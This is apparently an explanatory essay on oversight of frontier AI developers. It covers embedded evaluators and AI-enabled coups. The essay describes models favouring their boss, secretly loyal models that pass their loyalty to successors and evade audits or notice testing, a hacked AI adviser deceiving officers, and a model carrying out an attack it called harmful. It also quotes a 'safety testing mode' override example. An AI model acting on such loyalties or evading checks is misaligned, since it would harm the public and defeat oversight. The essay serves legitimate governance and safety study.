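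Founder control can also help safety. Zuckerberg could cancel a dangerous model and ignore shareholders who wanted the revenue, while a chief executive without voting control might fear dismissal. Investors often accept such control because it lets a founder plan for the long term. But the company's decisions then depend on the founder's judgement, and outsiders who doubt it can only sell their shares, sue or ask the government to intervene.

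### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to do this with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that the company cannot veto their published analysis. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees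 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A company can redact much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. From August to October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed staff about 15 times and took no payment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where evidence was missing, but readers mostly have to trust those conclusions.

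METR is free to disagree with Anthropic and has done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's own judgement of how far its models automate research also determines whether outside review is compulsory.

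*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Comparing METR to a bank supervisor is too generous, because a bank supervisor has legal authority while METR relies on an agreement with Anthropic. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against the charge that it would approve whatever the company does, though a friendly evaluator could also disagree on small points and stay quiet about larger ones.

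Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had described. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November:

| Organisation | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
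| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | It can't publish what employees tell it without OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
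| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms still give OpenAI a lot of control over testimony, which is often the only evidence of an unwritten order from an executive.

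Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and their access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious restriction because a developer's most capable models are often still internal.

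Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence, but its work is still closer to helping OpenAI than to auditing it.

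Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because nobody has an established method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A company's own tests may show only that it has trained its models to pass them. Until methods improve, evaluators must rely on judgement, and redactions make it harder for other researchers to check that judgement.

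### Seeing and stopping

An evaluator with excellent access may have no power to stop anything, while a board with the power to dismiss a chief executive may not know when to use it:

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Internal safety information and Transluce's unredacted findings | The release of a model |
| The Trust at Anthropic | Risk Reports, internal feedback on them and regular briefings | A Risk Report that depends heavily on marginal risk |
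| Anthropic's board | Risk Reports and internal feedback on them | The same reports, changes to the policy, and the chief executive's employment |
| At least 200 Anthropic employees | Unredacted Risk Reports | Nothing formally, though they can refuse to work |
| METR, Apollo and Transluce | Internal systems, within agreed limits | Nothing |
| Directors of a company whose founder controls the votes | Whatever they can get from management | Very little that the founder insists on |

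The row for employees may understate their power. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023, but in five days they reversed the board's decision to remove the chief executive. They were acting in support of a chief executive, and nobody knows whether the staff of a frontier developer would act together against one, especially with a share sale approaching.

Evaluators can influence a decision only if someone who can stop it hears from them in time. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce meets this condition fairly well. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee, and the committee will receive findings that the public can't see.

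Anthropic's policy is weaker on timing. When outside review is required, reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments may arrive 37 days after the directors got the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will have made their decision by then. Anthropic wants to move towards completing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. Even then, the directors would usually be reading about a decision the chief executive had already made.

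## The argument that one person could seize power with AI

OpenAI's staff were able to overturn their board's decision in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI could have done their jobs, their threat to leave would have mattered much less. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this reasoning to whole countries in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might cope with very advanced AI. The argument runs as follows:

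1. Every ruler, even a dictator, needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do.
3. AI that surpasses human experts could do their work.
4. Such AI could obey one person, openly or in secret, or one person could have the only access to it.
5. One person could therefore seize a country, including an established democracy, and keep it without anyone else's support.

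History supports the claims about cooperation and refusal fairly well. The claims about AI are forecasts, and they are much easier to doubt.

### Refusal in Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken power. The group included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so on paper it commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. They held the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow.

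Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the republic's parliament and denounced the coup plotters. Thousands of people came to defend the building, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. The plotters prepared to storm the parliament, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit were unwilling to attack, and army commanders held back. The coup collapsed on 21 August, after three civilians died.

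Accounts differ on who refused first. Some officers may have acted on principle, while others may have feared a massacre or doubted that the plotters would win. Whatever their reasons, their refusals stopped the assault.

Refusal often fails. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. But a plotter who needs many people takes a large risk. Suppose that a coup needs 100 officers and each is 95 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

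0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent

Real officers watch each other, which is why plotters try to make success look inevitable. If the plotter could replace the 100 officers with 100 copies of one AI model, the copies would probably all make the same choice, and the chance would be close to 95 percent. This similarity could also protect a country, because if one copy reliably refused, the others probably would too.

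### Three ways to do without accomplices

Forethought's first worry is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, which could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one example, an AI company builds a replacement for its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. The system would later agree to tamper with its successor if no law clearly forbade it. In another example, an army trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.

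Some models already favour a boss without instructions to do so. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight frontier models gave investment advice to a fictional company in 5,757 trials. The investments cost money upfront and paid off later, and the chief executive stood to earn a bonus for meeting a target. Explanations from models reporting to the chief executive treated the bonus target as a goal 5.7 percentage points more often than those from models reporting to an audit role, and checked that the advice would secure the bonus 10.3 points more often. A slanted investment memo is very far from a coup, but a company apparently can't assume that its AI workers will serve the company rather than their boss.

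Secret loyalty would be harder to oppose because nobody would know about it. An AI system could appear to serve the army or the government while working for someone else.

The remaining danger is exclusive access. A chief executive could demand a version of the company's best model without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that this saves time. If AI replaced the company's researchers, only a few leaders might still have a reason to use the strongest models. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of AI workers. This figure is very uncertain because it assumes that AI becomes as computationally efficient as the human brain, but even far fewer workers could give one person more expert help than most governments have.

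### Project Prometheus

Forethought illustrates all three dangers with a hypothetical case. In 2030 the US government puts frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, led by Nathan Reeves. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

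Each generation of AI passes the loyalty to the next, and outside testers don't detect it. The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks that have the same loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The story depends on several things going wrong:

| What happens | What has to be true |
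|---|---|
| AI systems that answer only to Reeves replace the researchers | Nobody above him insists on keeping human staff or sharing control |
| AI systems suggest the plot and carry it out | Their training doesn't make them refuse |
| The loyalty passes to each new generation | It survives retraining, and nobody else inspects the code or the data |
| Outside testers find nothing | No rival project is advanced enough to check |
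| The armed forces adopt the compromised systems | They depend on one supplier |
| The robots take the capital | People can't switch them off or defeat them |

Creating a single national project weakens several of these six obstacles at once, because it removes the rival developers who could have tested the systems or supplied alternatives. This makes the whole sequence more likely than it would be if the obstacles were separate. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless other risks require it. It accepts that a single project might be more secure against foreign spies and would have less reason to rush.

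Reeves also starts with a motive many people would respect, since he wants to keep a dangerous technology from the military. Screening for greed or malice would probably not have excluded him.

### How a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues describe the technical side of the problem in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). They use "principal" to mean the actor that a secretly loyal model serves.

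An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor chooses both the trigger and the harmful act in advance, while one who plants a secret loyalty chooses only a goal and leaves the model to work out how to serve it. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* explains that such a model would have to judge whether a situation offers an opportunity, what action would help its principal, and how likely it is to get caught.

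This makes some existing detection methods less useful, because they search for a shortcut between a trigger and a fixed response. But testers have fewer possibilities to check, because the list of governments, companies and powerful people who might plausibly corrupt a model is finite, while a trigger could be almost any string of words. A tester could give a model the same contract to review under many names and see whether it favours one of them.

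Such tests would still raise false alarms. With 500 possible principals and a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of them, a model with no secret loyalty would appear loyal to about 25. Testers would need to repeat the test in other situations, and a capable model might notice that it was being tested.

It is unclear how hard a broad loyalty would be to create. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that it would take more training data than a simple backdoor, which would make it easier to notice when inspecting the data. A commenter disagreed, because a frontier model already knows who the major governments are and what they want. The author accepted this but replied that knowing a principal's wishes is different from being disposed to pursue them. Only experiments can show how large that difference is.

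Filtering the data may not be enough. In one experiment, one model passed a fondness for the United Kingdom to another through text, even though researchers had removed open references to the country. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that narrow secret loyalties in small test models were also hard to detect from outside, although inspecting the training data worked better.

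### Who could insert one

Banerjee and Aarne compare the people and systems that might tamper with a model. A hostile state has money and expert hackers but usually has to break in or recruit someone. Terrorists would probably have to rely on corrupting public data. An employee already has access to the training systems but is limited by their permissions and expertise. Banerjee and Aarne also include an AI with goals of its own, which could tamper with a model while working for the developer.

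A chief executive doesn't fit the employee's profile very well, because they can order other people to do the work or direct thousands of AI engineers, so their own permissions and expertise don't limit them. This is why Forethought considers company leaders the greatest danger, especially after AI has replaced their staff.

Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build more test models, try existing defences on them, and study whether a hidden loyalty can be removed and whether an attacker could corrupt the monitors. Under their proposals, developers would test for loyalty to particular principals and control access to training, even for executives. Governments would buy AI from several companies and get their testing tools from someone other than the company being tested.

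The advice on testing tools is especially important because one person could corrupt both the model and the AI that examines it if the same developer supplies them.

### Whether AI could do this soon

A seizure of power with a robot army is not close. When Forethought published its argument in April 2025, it said that the necessary AI would be far more capable than anything then available, but that many researchers and industry leaders considered such AI plausible within five or ten years. Frontier models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help choose targets, but soldiers still do most of the fighting. Robots that could replace them at every task need much more development.

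A secret loyalty could also exist for years without giving anyone control of a country. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, including that the principal can train the AI to be loyal. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* places the danger at the point when AI matches human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then corrupt its successors. METR's November study of Anthropic suggests that this point is closer than it was in 2025.

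Hacking has advanced faster than robotics. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find software weaknesses and carry out multi-stage attacks without human help. One path in Forethought's argument, a coup by someone who breaks into military systems, now looks less speculative. But the path that relies on robots still requires an army with enough autonomous weapons to be worth hijacking.

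A coup that needs fewer accomplices is a more plausible near-term danger than one that needs none. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on. The adviser then tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. People still have to occupy the government buildings, but a hacked adviser could hide the kind of hesitation that officers in Moscow could see in one another.

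### Whether the plotter would stay in control

Someone who used AI to seize power might soon lose it to the AI. Forethought accepts that a model could pretend to be loyal, help with a coup and then take over from its leader. This is a good reason for a cautious person not to try. Current models would also be unreliable help in a coup. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 acknowledged that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out anyway.

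The risk of losing control of the AI might make a plotter hesitate, but it doesn't offer much protection to everyone else. A plotter may wrongly believe that the AI is under control, and the country could then end up under the AI's rule. Better methods for making AI do what people intend would reduce this danger, but they would also remove one of the plotter's reasons to hesitate, unless developers decided in advance whose intentions the AI should follow.

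If the AI did stay loyal, the new ruler's position could be unusually secure. Dictators normally have to share money and influence with the people who keep them in power. Forethought warns that a ruler with an AI workforce could replace even close allies, and that strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work.

### Sharing access without arming everyone

If several groups have equally capable AI, none of them can easily overpower the rest. But giving more people access to a dangerous model also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Forethought thinks the balance depends on what the AI can do:

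| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Planning and strategy | The public where possible, otherwise many independent bodies |

Anthropic roughly followed the advice on hacking. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so that they could find and fix weaknesses first. This made a surprise attack less likely to succeed. But each additional partner is another place where someone could get unauthorised access, as contractors did in April.

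The programme also left Anthropic to decide which companies deserved protection. It may have chosen well, but a government or hospital it left out had no obvious way to appeal. Under Forethought's approach, independent testers and legislators from several parties would also get access, or at least be able to see how others used the model. Logs and supervised sessions could give them much of the benefit of access without distributing more copies of the model.

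Forethought also wants armed forces to buy AI from several developers, so that no single hidden loyalty would be enough for a coup. Suppose that each of three suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of having corrupted its systems. The chance that all three have done so is only 0.0125 percent, but the chance that at least one has is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3 percent

Using three weapons suppliers helps only if no single supplier provides enough systems to win without the others. It helps even less if all three designed their weapons with the same developer's AI.

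### Rules, audits and logs

Written rules are the easiest remedy. A contract could forbid a government from using AI to benefit a political party, and a law could require several officials to approve any order to a large force of robots. Forethought suggests banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, which would leave human troops to deal with any uprising. It also proposes an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. These rules would be much easier to pass before anyone has a large robot force, since a leader who already has one could veto them.

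Auditors can look for secret loyalties, which a rule can't reveal. They would need the model's weights, its training data and the code that produced it, because questioning models from the outside has worked badly even on small ones. No frontier developer's current arrangement with evaluators clearly provides all of this. An audit provides little information about changes made after it ends, but a developer can record a digital fingerprint of the weights for auditors to compare later with the model in use.

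Logging is probably the most practical check on how leaders use AI. Many steps towards a coup look like normal work when viewed separately. An engineer might remove a model's safeguards to test them, and a lobbyist might ask for a strategy to win over a committee. Forethought would allow such tasks but record them and compare them with the person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people.

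The logs would have to cover the chief executive, and at least some of their readers should be people the chief executive can't dismiss. A leader could still order staff to switch the logging off, but that order would itself be a warning if somebody outside the company noticed the gap in the logs. Forethought thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, even safeguards that a determined leader could eventually remove could prevent many attempts.

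### Models that refuse their own developer

A model could also refuse unlawful orders itself, as the officers did in Moscow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, shows how this might work. The version of 27 October 2025 ranks instructions by authority: root rules, then system messages from OpenAI, then instructions from companies that build products on the model, and then those from users. Root rules are mostly prohibitions, including bans on breaking the law and contributing to catastrophic risks.

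OpenAI's system messages can't override a root rule. In one example, a system message puts the model into a "safety testing mode" and tells it to comply with every request, but the model should still refuse a prohibited one. The model should also refuse to debate how the rules apply, which might help against a leader who uses AI to write a clever legal excuse. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

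Doing nothing is a sensible default for an AI-controlled robot ordered to attack a parliament, but it is less helpful if the parliament's defences also run on AI and stop working because the law is in dispute.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that whoever was at the top level of the hierarchy in the February 2025 Model Spec could change the other rules. The October version partly answers this, because no message can change a root rule. But it requires trusting the people who train the model instead of the person who gives the order, because OpenAI writes the root rules and trains the model to follow them. A leader who controls the training could write new rules or train a model without any.

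This is still an improvement. Anyone with access to a system prompt can change it in a minute, as xAI's employee did with Grok. Retraining a frontier model takes much longer, normally involves many people and leaves records, so there are more chances for someone to object. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders notice when they change. Most of these advantages depend on people doing the training, so they would shrink if AI that answered to one executive took over that work.

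The refusals have gaps even without a dishonest leader. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the document and that versions without safeguards can be useful for safety testing. Anyone who controls such a version can avoid the refusals. Forethought recommends either requiring several people's permission to use one or not creating it.

Forethought and OpenAI disagree about what a model should do after refusing to help with a coup. Forethought wants the model to alert independent bodies. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid a model from whistleblowing on its own initiative, although the company monitors use and may report serious threats to the police after human review. The ban protects users from false accusations by a machine, but the review doesn't help much if the person asking for help is in charge of it. A possible compromise is to send alerts about the company's own leaders to an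 outside body, where a person would decide what to do.

Someone also has to decide which orders are unlawful. Training a model to follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules would give those people too much power. A committee could interpret the rules instead, but if every AI system deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup themselves. A model that relied on its own judgement might accept a loophole that no reasonable person would. Forethought has no complete answer but recommends testing models on a huge number of difficult cases, including absurd ones, before anyone relies on the models.

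OpenAI is also reluctant to let models judge orders too freely. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that training models to obey only instructions that fit its view of what is good for society would make OpenAI a judge of morality "at a very broad level". This is a fair objection to a model that refuses whatever its maker dislikes, but a weaker one to a short list of prohibitions that most people support, such as bans on helping someone cancel an election or disband a court.

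OpenAI rewrote the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). They include human agency, meaning people's ability to make their own choices, and faithfulness to human intent. These two usually agree, but they would conflict if the person giving the order wanted to take that ability away from everyone else. Testers could check which value a model follows by giving it orders that appear to come from OpenAI's chief executive.
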